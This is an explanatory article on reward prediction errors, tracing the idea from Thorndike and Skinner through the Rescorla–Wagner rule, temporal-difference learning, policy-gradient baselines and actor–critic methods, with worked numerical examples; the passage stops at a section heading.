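# Reward prediction error: how expectations turn a reward into a positive or negative learning signal

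## Reward, expectation and the signal that drives learning

A reward prediction error is the difference between the reward a learner receives and the reward it expected. Psychologists and neuroscientists use the idea to explain how animals and people learn from consequences, and computer scientists build it into programs that learn by trial and error. If a learner expects a reward of 10 and receives 6, the prediction error is −4, even though the reward itself is positive.

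reward prediction error = reward received − reward expected

If the learner updates on that error, it will expect a smaller reward next time. It may also become less likely to repeat the action, even though the action brought a reward.

A penalty can produce a positive error if it is smaller than the learner expected. Suppose the learner expects a penalty of 10, which counts as a reward of −10, but receives a penalty of only 3. The reward of −3 is still a loss, but it is 7 units better than expected, so the error is +7. An update based on that error would push behaviour in the same direction as an unexpected treat. The sign of the error alone therefore doesn't show whether the outcome itself was good.

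Wolfram Schultz (2024), in *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization*, explains that the same reward produces a positive error after a small prediction and a negative error after a large one. A reward of 6, for example, gives an error of +4 if the learner expected 2. If 6 arrives every time, the expectation approaches 6 and the error shrinks towards zero, even though the reward stays the same.

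Reward is a number for how good or bad an outcome is in itself, whatever the learner expected. Value is the total future reward that a learner expects from a situation, usually with less weight on later rewards. Sutton and Barto (2018) point out in *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook on programs that learn from reward, that a situation can bring little immediate reward and still have a high value because larger rewards regularly follow it. A policy is the learner's rule for choosing actions, usually a set of probabilities. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a diner who goes to a favourite restaurant 90% of the time and to others the remaining 10%.

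The reinforcement signal is the number that sets the direction and size of each learning update, and it may differ from the reward in both size and sign. In the opening example, the signal is −4 for a learner that updates on its prediction error and +6 for one that updates on the reward alone, so the same outcome would change the two learners in opposite directions.

Saying that a learner "expects" a reward of 10 means that it stores an estimate of 10, or behaves as if it did, and doesn't imply a conscious forecast. In practice, the reward and the expectation subtracted from it can be hard to tell apart. Sutton and Barto note that eating rewards a hungry animal more than one that has just had a satisfying meal, so the reward from the same food can fall with no change in expectation. An experimenter who sees an animal lose interest in its food has to work out whether the animal now finds the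 food less rewarding or had come to expect more.

### Reward and reinforcement in psychology

Psychologists had reasons to separate reward from reinforcement long before anyone wrote learning programs. In the 1890s, the American psychologist Edward Thorndike put food outside boxes and shut cats inside them. The cats could open the boxes by clawing a string, loop or button. They scrambled about until they hit on the right movement, and over repeated trials their escape times fell, in one case from 300 seconds to 6 or 7. Thorndike's early explanation was that the pleasure of success stamped in the movement that led to it.

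Thorndike (1911), in *Animal Intelligence*, generalized this into the law of effect. When satisfaction accompanies or closely follows a response, the bond between the situation and that response grows stronger, and the animal becomes more likely to respond the same way when the situation recurs. Discomfort weakens the bond, and greater satisfaction or discomfort changes it more.

This law does not involve expectation. The psychologist Eliot Hearst, describing Thorndike's theory, stresses that the animals did not come to "expect" anything. Instead, the effect of a response automatically strengthened or weakened the bond between the situation and that response. On the plainest reading, a learner that receives a reward of 6 should repeat what it did, and being used to 10 should make no difference.

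By 1911, Thorndike no longer defined satisfaction by pleasure. He defined a satisfying state of affairs as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to attain or preserve, and an annoying one as one that the animal commonly avoids and abandons. Perhaps unintentionally, this lets the law of effect account for an animal that is used to a reward of 10 and turns away from 6, because the 6 is then annoying by definition. But it also means that the law no longer predicts much in advance. Thorndike accepted that only observation could establish with any certainty what satisfies a given animal in a given condition.

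He also saw that equal rewards need not strengthen behaviour equally. He asked his readers to imagine four boxes whose doors open one, five, fifty and five hundred seconds after a cat turns a button. The cat gets food and freedom from every box, but it would learn fastest in the box with the shortest delay and would almost certainly never learn in the box with the longest.

Psychologists commonly use "reward" for an object or event, such as food, that an animal seeks out and will work to get. Reinforcement is the strengthening of a pattern of behaviour, and the change must outlast the event that caused it. A stimulus that only catches an animal's attention or makes it more active for a while is not a reinforcer. As far as Sutton and Barto know, the word "reinforcement" first appeared in this sense in the 1927 English translation of Ivan Pavlov's work on conditioned reflexes, the learned responses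 that dogs and other animals make to signals of food.

B. F. Skinner, who built an influential school of psychology on the idea of reinforcement, set a strict test for it in *Science and Human Behavior* (1953). The experimenter records how often an animal makes a response, arranges for an event to follow that response, and checks whether the frequency changes. Skinner accepted no other way of finding out whether an event reinforces. He did not think people could reliably report what reinforced their own behaviour, since they may never notice the connection. He considered it fair to classify an event as reinforcing because behaviour increased after it, but warned that it is circular to then explain the increase by saying that the event is reinforcing.

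Prediction error partly avoids that circularity. Given the size of a reward and the learner's history of past rewards, a theorist can calculate beforehand which outcomes should strengthen a response and which should weaken it. But someone still has to establish what the reward is worth to the animal.

In Aubrey Daniels International's *Reward or Reinforce?*, Andy Lattal, a psychologist at West Virginia University, mentions an observation from the 1970s that electric shocks can reinforce the response that produces them, though few people would call a shock a reward. He also quotes a glossary by the psychologist A. C. Catania, who held that one reinforces responses, not organisms, and that people who speak of rewarding an organism often have other effects in mind as well. J. E. R. Staddon, whom Lattal quotes and disagrees with, objected that "reinforcement" implied more precision than was justified,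 because researchers had no agreed account of the underlying process.

Skinner's term "negative reinforcement" often causes confusion. He meant that removing something unpleasant, such as a loud noise, makes a response more frequent. A negative reinforcement signal, in the sense of a learning update, makes a response less likely. The unexpectedly small penalty closely resembles Skinner's negative reinforcement, and its learning signal is positive, at +7. Usage still varies. Schultz, for example, writes that negative prediction errors provide negative reinforcement, meaning that they steer behaviour away from an outcome.

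### Reward signals and reinforcement signals

Sutton and Barto apply the distinction to computing, with two changes. They treat a reward as a number inside the learner, more like a signal in the brain than a drop of juice. They also use "reinforcement" for weakening as well as strengthening, which they admit conflicts with the word's everyday meaning.

They then distinguish the two signals by function. The reward signal defines the problem, since the learner's only goal is to collect as much reward as possible over the long run. The reinforcement signal directs the changes a learning algorithm makes to the policy, the value estimates, or the learner's model of its surroundings.

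In their working definition, a learning program stores adjustable numbers, called parameters, and after each experience it works out which ones to change and in what proportions. The reinforcement signal is the number that multiplies all of these changes. A large signal produces large changes, a signal of zero leaves the parameters as they were, and a negative signal reverses the direction of the changes.

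In some algorithms the multiplier is the reward itself, so a reward of 6 encourages the action whatever the learner expected. In most of the textbook's algorithms, the multiplier is the reward adjusted by other information, mainly the learner's own value estimates. Whether a reward of 6 counts for or against an action therefore depends on the learning rule as well as the reward.

The reward and reinforcement signals can also occur at different times. Suppose a light reliably comes on shortly before food. When the light comes on without warning, the reward at that moment is zero, but the reinforcement signal in temporal-difference learning is positive. This method calculates the prediction error moment by moment and includes changes in expected future reward, which the light increases.

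Sutton and Barto think it unlikely that an animal has a single master reward signal. They treat the reward number as an abstraction that sums up many neural systems, each assessing some good or bad quality of what the animal senses. In their view, calling a burst of neural activity a reinforcement signal is a conjecture that it works like the corresponding term in an algorithm.

They also concede that a single scale from penalty to reward fits animals poorly, because attraction and aversion have different properties and involve different brain mechanisms. This matters most when a penalty is smaller than expected. A program can subtract −10 from −3 to get +7, but it is an open question whether, in an animal, relief from an expected harm is the same kind of event as an unexpected treat.

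### Three claims that often run together

People will probably say that the learner that expected 10 and got 6 was disappointed, lowered its hopes and lost interest in what it had been doing. This makes three separate claims: that somebody feels the error, that the error changes a prediction, and that it changes the probability of an action. The word "reward" makes these claims easy to confuse. *Distinct cholinergic circuits underlie discrete effects of reward on attention* (2024) points out that scientists use the word as shorthand for pleasure, learning and motivation, which are connected but separable.

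Evidence that a learner predicts reward comes from what it does in anticipation, such as a dog salivating at a bell, and from tests of whether it learns anything about a new cue when an older cue already predicts the food. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, add two more kinds of evidence: recordings of brain cells that respond to the mismatch between prediction and outcome, and experiments that stimulate those cells to see whether learning follows. None of this requires the animal to earn the reward, and in Pavlov's procedure the food arrives whatever the dog does.

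To study actions, researchers count how often an animal presses a lever or picks one option over another, before and after an outcome that differs from what it expected. The more convincing experiments produce the supposed signal directly and keep the reward the same, so a change in the animal's choices cannot be due to a change in the reward.

A prediction can change while behaviour stays the same. Suppose an error of −4 lowers a learner's estimate for an action from 10 to 8. If the best alternative is worth 3, a learner that always takes the best option will keep choosing the same action. Sutton and Barto describe a 1929 experiment in which rats that explored a maze without food gave little sign of having learned anything. Once food appeared in the goal box, they rapidly caught up with rats that had found food there all along, so they had evidently already learned the layout. The experiment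 shows why behaviour is an imperfect measure of what an animal has come to predict, though it does not show that a reward prediction error taught the rats the maze.

Many theories use the same error to update both predictions and actions. In actor–critic algorithms, one component learns to predict reward, another learns the policy (which actions to take), and the same error trains both. This is a popular design choice, but evidence that an error updates predictions is not evidence that it also updates actions.

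People's own reports are the most direct evidence of what they feel. *A link between age, affect, and predictions?* (2022) summarises work by Rutledge and colleagues in which people rated their happiness during a gambling task. The ratings rose after positive prediction errors and fell after negative ones. Researchers can also look for brain activity that tracks such ratings, but they need the ratings to interpret that activity, and rats cannot provide them.

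Bad feelings also don't reliably go with less effort. Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, notes that frustration at missing an expected reward can make animals, including humans, work harder to get it. An observer who inferred the feeling from the change in effort would mistake it for a good one.

Researchers have long used the language of pleasure to describe learning signals. In 1948 Alan Turing sketched a machine with what he called a "pleasure-pain system", in which a pain stimulus cancelled the machine's tentative choices and a pleasure stimulus made them permanent. The names describe what the stimuli did to the machine's stored instructions, and the machine would work the same way under any other names.

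Sutton and Barto also use the comparison, but they liken pleasure and pain to the reward, while everyday talk of disappointment ties the feeling to the error. The arithmetic is the same under both analogies, but for the learner that expected 10 and received 6, the textbook one suggests something mildly pleasant and the everyday one something mildly unpleasant.

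## How prediction-error learning rules work

The standard learning rules move an expectation by a fraction of the prediction error. Suppose a learner expects a reward of 10 and receives 6, an error of −4. If it lowered its expectation all the way to 6, a single bad result would erase what it had learned from every earlier reward, but if it kept expecting 10, it would never adjust to a lasting change.

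In *Reinforcement learning in the brain*, Niv traces this approach to one of the first detailed mathematical accounts of learning, published by Bush and Mosteller in 1951, and to Kamin's 1969 argument that animals learn only when an outcome surprises them.

### The Rescorla–Wagner rule

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner (1972), in *A theory of Pavlovian conditioning*, combined the two ideas. Their rule gives the change in what an animal has learned about a cue, such as a light or tone, after one trial of a Pavlovian experiment:

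ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

- V is the associative strength of one cue, a number for how strongly that cue predicts the outcome. ΔV is the change in V after the trial.
- α depends on the cue. Animals tend to learn faster about a loud tone than a faint one, so the loud tone has a larger α.
- β depends on the outcome and sets how quickly an animal learns about it.
- λ is the highest associative strength that the outcome can support. A large meal has a larger λ than a small one.
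- ΣV adds up the associative strengths of all the cues present on the trial, which gives the animal's total prediction.

The part in brackets is the prediction error. The outcome can be unpleasant, such as a tail pinch, and the cue then comes to predict the pinch.

Daw and Tobler (2014), in *Value Learning through Reinforcement*, write the rule in terms of reward. The reward r replaces λ, value replaces associative strength, and a single learning rate between 0 and 1, again written α, replaces the two separate rates. With only one cue present, the rule becomes:

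error = r − V

new V = V + α × error

Suppose a learner with a learning rate of 0.2 starts with no expectation and receives a reward of 10 on every trial. After long training, its expectation has reached 10, and then the reward drops to 6.

| Trial | Reward | Value before | Error | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | +10 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | +8 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 10 | 3.6 | +6.4 | 4.88 |
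| First trial after the cut | 6 | 10 | −4 | 9.2 |
| Second trial after the cut | 6 | 9.2 | −3.2 | 8.56 |

Each trial closes a fifth of the remaining gap. The value passes 8.9 after ten trials and 9.8 after twenty, and keeps approaching 10. After the cut, it falls towards 6 in the same way. The errors are negative throughout this decline, although every trial brings a reward of 6.

The errors after the cut add up to −20, because the value has to fall by 4 and each unit of error moves it by only 0.2. With a learning rate of 0.5, the errors would be −4, −2, −1 and so on, totaling −8. Both learners end up expecting 6, but the slower one accumulates much more negative error.

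Daw and Tobler rearrange the update to show that the new value is a weighted average of the old value and the latest reward, with weights of 80% and 20% in this example. The old value was also such an average, so the learner's expectation blends all its past rewards. The latest reward counts for 20%, the one before for 16%, the one before that for 12.8%, and so on. A higher learning rate makes the learner forget older rewards faster.

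If rewards vary at random, the errors never disappear. Suppose a fair coin decides between a reward of 10 and nothing. The learned value stays near the average of 5, so a win gives an error of about +5 and a loss about −5. With a learning rate of 0.2, a win raises the value from 5 to 6, and a loss on the next trial lowers it to 4.8. Sutton and Barto explain that a learner can converge on the exact average by reducing its learning rate with experience, for example to 1/n on the nth trial. But the learner then adapts slowly if the average reward changes, so a constant rate is often better when such changes are likely.

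When several cues appear together, the rule compares the reward with their combined prediction. If a tone already predicts the full reward, adding a light produces no error, so the learner learns nothing about the light. Psychologists call this effect blocking. Errors can also turn negative with no change in reward. If a tone and a light have each separately come to predict a reward of 10, the learner predicts 20 when both appear together, receives the usual 10 and has an error of −10. At a learning rate of 0.2, each cue's prediction drops from 10 to 8. If the pairing continues, each settles at 5. Niv counts this effect, called over-expectation, among the model's successes because the rule predicted it before anyone had observed it.

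Researchers have applied the rule well beyond animal learning. Siegel and Allan (1996), in *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, list uses in research on how people sort things into categories, on how they judge whether two things go together, and on colour aftereffects. Sutton and Barto say the rule is essentially the same as one that Widrow and Hoff published in 1960, which engineers use to fit curves to data.

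According to Sutton and Barto, Rescorla and Wagner did not specify how associative strength (V) turns into responses, and assumed only that a higher V makes a response stronger or more likely and that a negative V produces none. An experimenter who counts drops of saliva therefore needs a further assumption to infer V.

### Errors when prospects change

The Rescorla–Wagner rule treats each trial as one event, with one prediction and one outcome. Niv points out that it therefore cannot account for the effects of timing within a trial, such as whether a tone comes before the food or at the same time.

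The Rescorla–Wagner rule also fails on second-order conditioning, in which one cue gains value from another. Sutton and Barto describe one of Pavlov's experiments, in which a dog had learned that the sound of a metronome meant food. The experimenters then showed it a black square followed by the metronome, without any food. Within ten trials the dog salivated at the square. Under the rule, the square should instead lose value, as Daw and Tobler explain with a similar example. If the metronome has a value of 10 and the square 0, the learner predicts 10, receives nothing and has an error of −10. With a learning rate of 0.2, the square's value falls to −2, although the dog's behaviour suggests that it rose.

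Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton and Barto developed as a model of conditioning, deals with both problems. Its moment-by-moment error is:

temporal-difference error = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here V(now) is the value of the situation the learner is leaving, r is the reward it receives on the way to the next one, and V(next) is the value of the situation it enters. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 one step further away counts for 9.

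*An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (Jensen, 2023) gives three ways to understand γ. The learner may care more about rewards that come soon. The task may have a fixed chance of ending or changing at each step, 10% if γ is 0.9, so later rewards are less likely to arrive. Or γ may be only a technical device that makes learning less noisy, which would fit the common practice of training programs with discounting and then judging them without it.

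The formula follows from the definition of value as the total discounted reward to come. That total is the next reward plus γ times everything that comes after it. If a learner's values are correct, V(now) equals r + γV(next) on average. Any consistent gap between the two means at least one value is wrong. The learner reduces the gap by adding the error, times the learning rate, to V(now).

To calculate the average prediction error exactly, a learner would need to know the probability of every possible next situation and reward. An animal rarely knows these probabilities, but Niv explains that it doesn't need them. It can treat each experience as a sample and correct its prediction slightly, and the chance variations average out over many experiences.

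If γ is 0, the formula reduces to r − V(now), the error from the previous rule. With a larger γ, the error also reflects the change in expected future reward. Sutton and Barto give the example of a driver who expects to be home in 30 minutes. After 25 minutes, the driver is stuck in a traffic jam and expects the trip to take another 25. A temporal-difference learner starts moving its first estimate from 30 towards 50 while still on the road, whereas a learner that waits for the final outcome can correct that estimate only once it gets home.

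Mathematicians have proved that correcting one guess with another converges to the correct values if the learner keeps to one policy, stores a separate value for each situation, and reduces its learning rate suitably over time. With a small constant rate, the values are right on average.

### A cue, a delay and a reward

Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable times. One step later a short delay begins, and one step after that the learner receives a reward of 10. The discount factor is 0.9. Since nothing announces the light, take the value of the time before it as 0. (A real learner might give that time a small positive value, because a light will turn up eventually.)

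After enough trials, the delay has a value of 10, because a reward of 10 comes next and nothing follows it. The light has a value of 9, because it comes one step earlier. The errors are then:

| Event | Calculation | Error |
|---|---|---|
| The light comes on | 0 + 0.9 × 9 − 0 | +8.1 |
| The delay begins | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 | 0 |
| The reward of 10 arrives | 10 + 0 − 10 | 0 |
| No reward arrives | 0 + 0 − 10 | −10 |
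| A reward of 6 arrives instead | 6 + 0 − 10 | −4 |

The last three rows are alternative endings to the same trial. The error at the light is 8.1 rather than 9 because the learner discounts the light's value by the one time step between the moment before the light and the light itself.

Errors appear first at the reward, then at earlier events on later trials. On the first trial every value is 0, so the only error is +10 when the reward arrives. With a learning rate of 0.2, the value of the delay rises to 2. On the second trial, the start of the delay produces an error of +1.8, and the light's value rises to 0.36. On the third trial, the light produces an error for the first time, of about +0.3. Over these three trials, the error at the reward shrinks from 10 to 8 to 6.4, as in the simpler rule.

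Learning can go faster if the learner keeps a fading record, called an eligibility trace, of the situations it has just been in. A single prediction error when the reward arrives can then raise the values of both the light and the delay.

If a tone now reliably comes one step before the light, the error moves back again, this time to the tone. The tone acquires a value of 8.1 and produces an error of about +7.3, and the light no longer produces one. In general, the positive error ends up at the earliest event that predicts the reward.

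The same arithmetic explains Pavlov's black square. Suppose the metronome has a value of 9, like the light. Moving from a square worth 0 to a metronome worth 9 gives an error of +8.1, so the square gains value although no food follows. But each trial without food also gives a negative error when the food should have come, so the metronome loses its value over repeated trials. This fits Sutton and Barto's remark that second-order conditioning is hard to sustain unless the experimenter mixes in some trials with food.

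The error of −10 comes at one particular moment only if the learner can tell the end of the delay from any other time. Many models give the learner a separate internal signal for every moment after a cue, as if it had a perfect clock. Sutton and Barto consider this unrealistic as a theory of the brain, and cite colleagues who call it a "useful fiction". If the learner had a vaguer sense of time, its error would be less precisely timed.

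### How high expectations cost a learner later

When the light comes on and the reward then fails to arrive, the learner has an error of +8.1 followed by one of −10. These cancel if we discount later errors at the same rate as later rewards, because the −10 comes two steps after the +8.1 and so counts as 0.81 × −10 = −8.1.

This is no coincidence. Write the three errors in a trial as δ₁, δ₂ and δ₃, the rewards as r₁, r₂ and r₃, and the values of the successive situations as V₁ to V₄. Discounting each later error by another factor of γ gives:

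δ₁ + γδ₂ + γ²δ₃

= (r₁ + γV₂ − V₁) + γ(r₂ + γV₃ − V₂) + γ²(r₃ + γV₄ − V₃)

= r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ − V₁ + γ³V₄

Every value in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and drops out. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum, because it collapses like a telescope. The rewards that remain make up the return, which is the total discounted reward the learner actually receives. For a trial of any length:

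discounted sum of errors = return − starting value + discounted final value

The last term is zero if the episode is over, since no reward can follow. Sutton and Barto show that the errors then add up to the return minus the starting value.

A learner that begins just before the light has a starting value of 0. If it receives a reward of 10, the return and the sum of its discounted errors are both 8.1. If it receives nothing, both are 0. If it receives 6, the errors are +8.1 and −4, which add up to 4.86 after discounting, the same as the discounted value of the reward. If the learner instead begins when the light is already on, its starting value is 9, and a reward of 6 gives a return of 5.4 and a sum of −3.6. The reward is the same, but the sum no longer includes the positive error that occurred when the light came on.

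Raising the learner's expectations partway through does not change the total discounted prediction error. Suppose the learner values the delay at 15 instead of the correct 10. The start of the delay now produces an error of +4.5, and the reward of 10 then produces an error of −5. Discounting turns the −5 into −4.5, so the two errors cancel. A higher starting value, however, lowers the total by the same amount, unless the learner also receives more reward.

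The final value matters if someone stops adding up the errors before the reward arrives. During the delay, the errors already total 8.1, all of it from a reward the learner has not yet received.

Sutton and Barto's driver provides an everyday version. On another trip home, the driver's estimate of the total travel time starts at 30 minutes and changes to 40, 35, 40 and then 43, and the trip takes 43. Without discounting, the errors are +10, −5, +5, +3 and 0. They add up to 13, the difference between the actual time and the first estimate. (Here the "rewards" are minutes on the road, so a positive error means a longer trip than expected.)

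The result holds only if the errors are discounted and the values stay fixed during the episode. If the +8.1 and the −10 count equally, the learner that receives nothing ends up with −1.9 instead of 0. If an update changes the value of a situation after the learner enters it but before it leaves, the plus and minus terms no longer match. Sutton and Barto note that the result may still hold approximately when the learning rate is small.

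### Optimistic starting values

A learner has to start with some expectation. Programmers often choose 0, but a deliberately high starting value can make a program explore.

Suppose a left lever always gives a reward of 6 and a right lever always gives 4. The learner starts by expecting 10 from each, has a learning rate of 0.2 and always presses the lever with the higher estimate. It tries the left lever first, and its estimate for that lever falls to 9.2. It then tries the right lever, whose estimate falls from 10 to 8.8, so it switches back to the left. After five presses of the right lever, that lever's estimate has dropped below 6. The left lever's estimate always stays above 6, so from then on the learner presses only the left. The learner settled on the better lever through negative errors alone, even though every reward was positive.

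A learner that starts with both estimates at 0 can get stuck. If it happens to press the right lever first and receives a reward of 4, the error is +4 and the right lever's estimate rises to 0.8, while the left lever's stays at 0. The learner then keeps pressing the right lever and never finds out that the left one gives a larger reward.

Sutton and Barto tested optimistic starting estimates on 2,000 randomly generated tasks, each with ten actions whose average rewards clustered around 0. One program started with an estimate of +5 for every action, which was far too optimistic, and always took the action with the highest estimate. Sutton and Barto call such a learner "disappointed". Another program started with estimates of 0 and acted at random a tenth of the time. The optimistic program did worse at first because it explored more, but later it chose the best action more often than the other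 program did.

They regard the method as a simple trick with limited uses. The push to explore fades as the estimates become realistic. If a different lever becomes the better one a thousand presses later, the high starting value won't make the learner explore again.

With a constant learning rate, the starting value never disappears from the estimate. At a rate of 0.2, it still has a weight of about 11% after ten updates and about 1% after twenty. A learner that instead averages its rewards drops an action's starting value after trying that action once.

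### Unequal learning rates

So far, positive and negative errors of the same size have moved the value by the same amount. If a learner gives one kind more weight, it can settle on an expectation that differs from the average reward.

Suppose a reward is equally likely to be 0 or 10, and a positive error counts three times as much as a negative one. The value V stops drifting when the upward and downward pushes balance:

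½ × 3 × (10 − V) = ½ × 1 × (V − 0)

This gives V = 7.5. If negative errors count three times as much instead, V is 2.5. With equal weights, V is 5, the ordinary average.

If both learners then receive a reward of 5, the one that expects 7.5 has an error of −2.5, and the one that expects 2.5 has an error of +2.5. They update in opposite directions even though they have had the same experience, and neither expectation is a mistake that more training would correct.

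Statisticians call these balance points expectiles. An ordinary average minimizes the sum of squared errors when errors on both sides count equally. An expectile minimizes that sum when errors on one side count more. Here 7.5 is the 0.75 expectile, because positive errors carry three quarters of the total weight. Similarly, 2.5 is the 0.25 expectile.

*Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* (Bellini, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2026) proves that a learner with unequal weights settles at the expectile. The proof covers rewards that stay within fixed limits and are drawn independently from the same distribution. The learning rate must also shrink over time, but slowly enough that the learner can still move away from a bad starting value. With a constant rate, the value would keep fluctuating around the expectile.

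Bellini and colleagues focus on a theory of choice that Gul published in 1991. In that theory, people compare a gamble's possible outcomes with the value of the gamble itself, and shortfalls can weigh more than gains. Bellini and colleagues show that Gul's formula gives the same value as the learning rule. Someone who gives shortfalls three times the weight of gains would value the gamble between 0 and 10 at 2.5 and prefer a certain 3. With the weights reversed, they would value the gamble at 7.5 and prefer it to a certain 7.

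Bellini and colleagues use the terms elation and disappointment, and describe the theory as capturing joy and sadness. But their proof about learning uses only the two weights. It shows how a program or a brain could arrive at Gul's number, and it holds whether or not a shortfall feels like anything.

Unequal weights also mean that prediction errors need not average out to zero, even after unlimited training. A learner that expects 7.5 has errors of +2.5 and −7.5 equally often, so its average error is −2.5. The learner that expects 2.5 has an average error of +2.5. A group of learners with different weights would hold a range of expectations about the same reward, and some neuroscientists think that dopamine cells work this way. The learners that give the most weight to positive errors would, on average, receive rewards that fall furthest short of their expectations.

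## How expectations enter the rule that changes behaviour

A long run of negative prediction errors may leave a learner's choices unchanged. Suppose a learner expects a reward of 10 from a left lever and 5 from a right lever, and always presses the lever with the higher estimate. If the left lever starts giving only 6, its estimate drops to 9.2 after one press (with a learning rate of 0.2) and then falls towards 6. Because the estimate stays above 5, the learner keeps pressing the left lever.

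A less rigid learner would respond to these errors by pressing the left lever less often. Many programs choose by the softmax rule, which makes each action's probability proportional to e (about 2.718) raised to the power of its estimate. Under this rule, the learner presses the left lever 99.3% of the time when the estimates are 10 and 5, 98.5% after the first reward of 6, and about 73% once the left lever's estimate falls to 6. The left lever produces the same errors for both learners, so the difference in their behaviour comes from the choice rule.

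### Learning a policy directly

Policy-gradient methods can work without estimating each action's reward. The learner stores a number for each action, called a logit or preference, and softmax turns these into probabilities. Sutton and Barto stress that a preference is not a forecast of reward. Adding 1,000 to every preference leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between preferences.

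After each action, the learner subtracts a baseline from the reward and changes the logits (α is the learning rate):

change in the chosen action's logit = α × (reward − baseline) × (1 − its probability)

change in any other action's logit = −α × (reward − baseline) × that action's probability

The reinforcement signal is the reward minus the baseline. A positive signal makes the chosen action more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. The action doesn't first have to fall behind another action, as the left lever did.

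On average, these formulas move the logits along the gradient, the direction that raises the expected reward fastest. Suppose action A pays 6, action B pays 10, and the learner picks each half the time. With α set to 1 and no baseline, choosing A changes A's logit by 6 × ½ = +3, and choosing B changes A's logit by −10 × ½ = −5. The average change is −1. With a baseline of 8, choosing A changes A's logit by (6 − 8) × ½ = −1, and choosing B changes it by −(10 − 8) × ½ = −1.

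| Baseline | Change in A's logit after choosing A | Change in A's logit after choosing B | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +3 | −5 | −1 | 16 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 10 | −2 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | −497 | +495 | −1 | 246,016 |

The variance of the update is its average squared distance from its mean, so it measures how much the update depends on which action the learner happens to pick. Without a baseline, a reward of 6 makes A more likely, even though A is the worse action. The learner still improves on average, because the other action's reward of 10 produces a larger update in the opposite direction. With a baseline of 8, the average reward under this policy, the same reward of 6 makes A less likely, and every update favours the better action.

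Sutton and Barto compared learners with and without a baseline on their ten-action tasks, after raising the average rewards from around 0 to around +4. The baseline was the running average of past rewards. The increase made no difference to the learner with the baseline, but the learner without one did significantly worse.

The classic policy-gradient method for longer tasks is REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992. It waits until the end of an episode and uses the return from each action onwards:

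change in parameters = α × (return − baseline) × (gradient of the action's probability ÷ that probability)

The gradient gives the direction that most increases the probability of repeating the action. Dividing by that probability corrects for how often the learner takes the action. Without this correction, common actions would receive more updates, and the learner could come to favour them even if they didn't earn the most reward.

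In one of Sutton and Barto's examples, a learner has to get out of a short corridor and receives a reward of −1 for every step. It can't tell the positions apart, and in one of them "left" and "right" are swapped. Its best policy is to choose right about 59% of the time, which gives an average return of −11.6. Because every return is negative, every update without a baseline makes the learner less likely to repeat the action it just took. Subtracting the expected return as a baseline makes the signal positive when a trip is quicker than usual, and in this example it made learning much faster.

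### Why the baseline cancels out on average

Write π(a) for the probability of action a, ∇π(a) for its gradient, and b for the baseline. To find what the baseline contributes to the average update, weight its effect on each action by that action's probability and add up:

Σ π(a) × b × ∇π(a) ÷ π(a) = b × Σ ∇π(a) = b × ∇(Σ π(a)) = b × ∇1 = 0

The probabilities always add up to 1, so raising some of them lowers others by the same total. In the example, the baseline of 8 subtracts 4 from the update to A's logit when the learner picks A and adds 4 when it picks B.

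The baseline b can vary between situations, and Sutton and Barto recommend varying it. Where every action leads to a large reward, only a high baseline separates the better actions from the worse ones. But b has to be the same for every action in a situation, or it can't be factored out of the sum.

Suppose the learner subtracts each action's own expected reward, 6 for A and 10 for B. If it predicts both rewards perfectly, every signal is zero and the policy never improves, although B is better. To shift its choices towards B, the learner needs to compare each reward with what it expects from the situation as a whole.

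The proof also assumes that the learner draws its actions from its current policy. Suppose it still favours neither action, but learns from the records of another learner, which chose A 75% of the time. Without a baseline, the average change in A's logit is 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 5 = +1, which favours the worse action. With a baseline of 8, it is −1. Programmers can correct for such off-policy data by multiplying each update by the learner's own probability of the action divided by the other learner's probability. These importance weights are ⅔ for A and 2 for B, and they make the average change −1 with or without the baseline.

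Multiplying every signal by the same positive number is harmless, because it has the same effect as changing the learning rate. But using different multipliers in different situations can change what the policy learns. Suppose one parameter affects behaviour in two equally common situations, and its average update is +3 in the first and −1 in the second, so it rises overall. If the programmer divides the signals in the first situation by 10, the +3 becomes +0.3 and the parameter falls.

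### Advantage and actor–critic learning

The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average action in the same situation:

advantage = Q(a) − V(now)

Q(a) is the total discounted reward the learner can expect if it takes action a now and follows its policy afterwards. V(now) is the average of these values, weighted by how often the policy takes each action. In the example, V(now) is 8, so A has an advantage of −2 and B an advantage of +2.

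A reward of 6 from A therefore produces a signal of −2 even if the learner knew that A pays exactly 6, because the learner's expectation before choosing was 8. Subtracting the reward it expected from A would give 0 instead. Both calculations fit the phrase "reward minus expectation".

When rewards vary by chance, a single reward can also produce a signal with the wrong sign. If B gives a reward of 4 or 16 with equal probability, its advantage is still +2, but a reward of 4 produces a signal of −4 and makes the better action less likely.

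Actor–critic methods don't wait for the whole return. They train the policy with the temporal-difference error of the critic, the component that learns the values. This works because the average of r + γV(next) after action a is Q(a), provided the values are accurate. Subtracting V(now) gives:

average temporal-difference error after action a = Q(a) − V(now) = advantage of a

Suppose that A and B bring no immediate reward but lead to situations worth 6 and 10. V(now) is 8, so without discounting the error is −2 for A and +2 for B as soon as the learner arrives, before it receives any reward.

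Some of the critic's mistakes change what the learner learns on average, and others don't. If the critic puts V(now) at 11 instead of 8, the errors become −5 and −1. Both actions now look bad, but the average change in A's logit is still −1, because a mistake in V(now) shifts both errors equally, as a different baseline would. If the critic instead values the situation after A at 12, the error after A is +4 and the average change becomes +0.5. The learner then drifts towards A, the worse action, until the critic corrects that value.

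Sutton and Barto think this risk of bias is often worth taking because relying on the critic's values reduces variance and speeds up learning. They reserve the name "actor–critic" for methods that use the value of the next situation in this way. They exclude REINFORCE with a learned baseline because it uses the learned value only for comparison.

### Baselines can change which action wins

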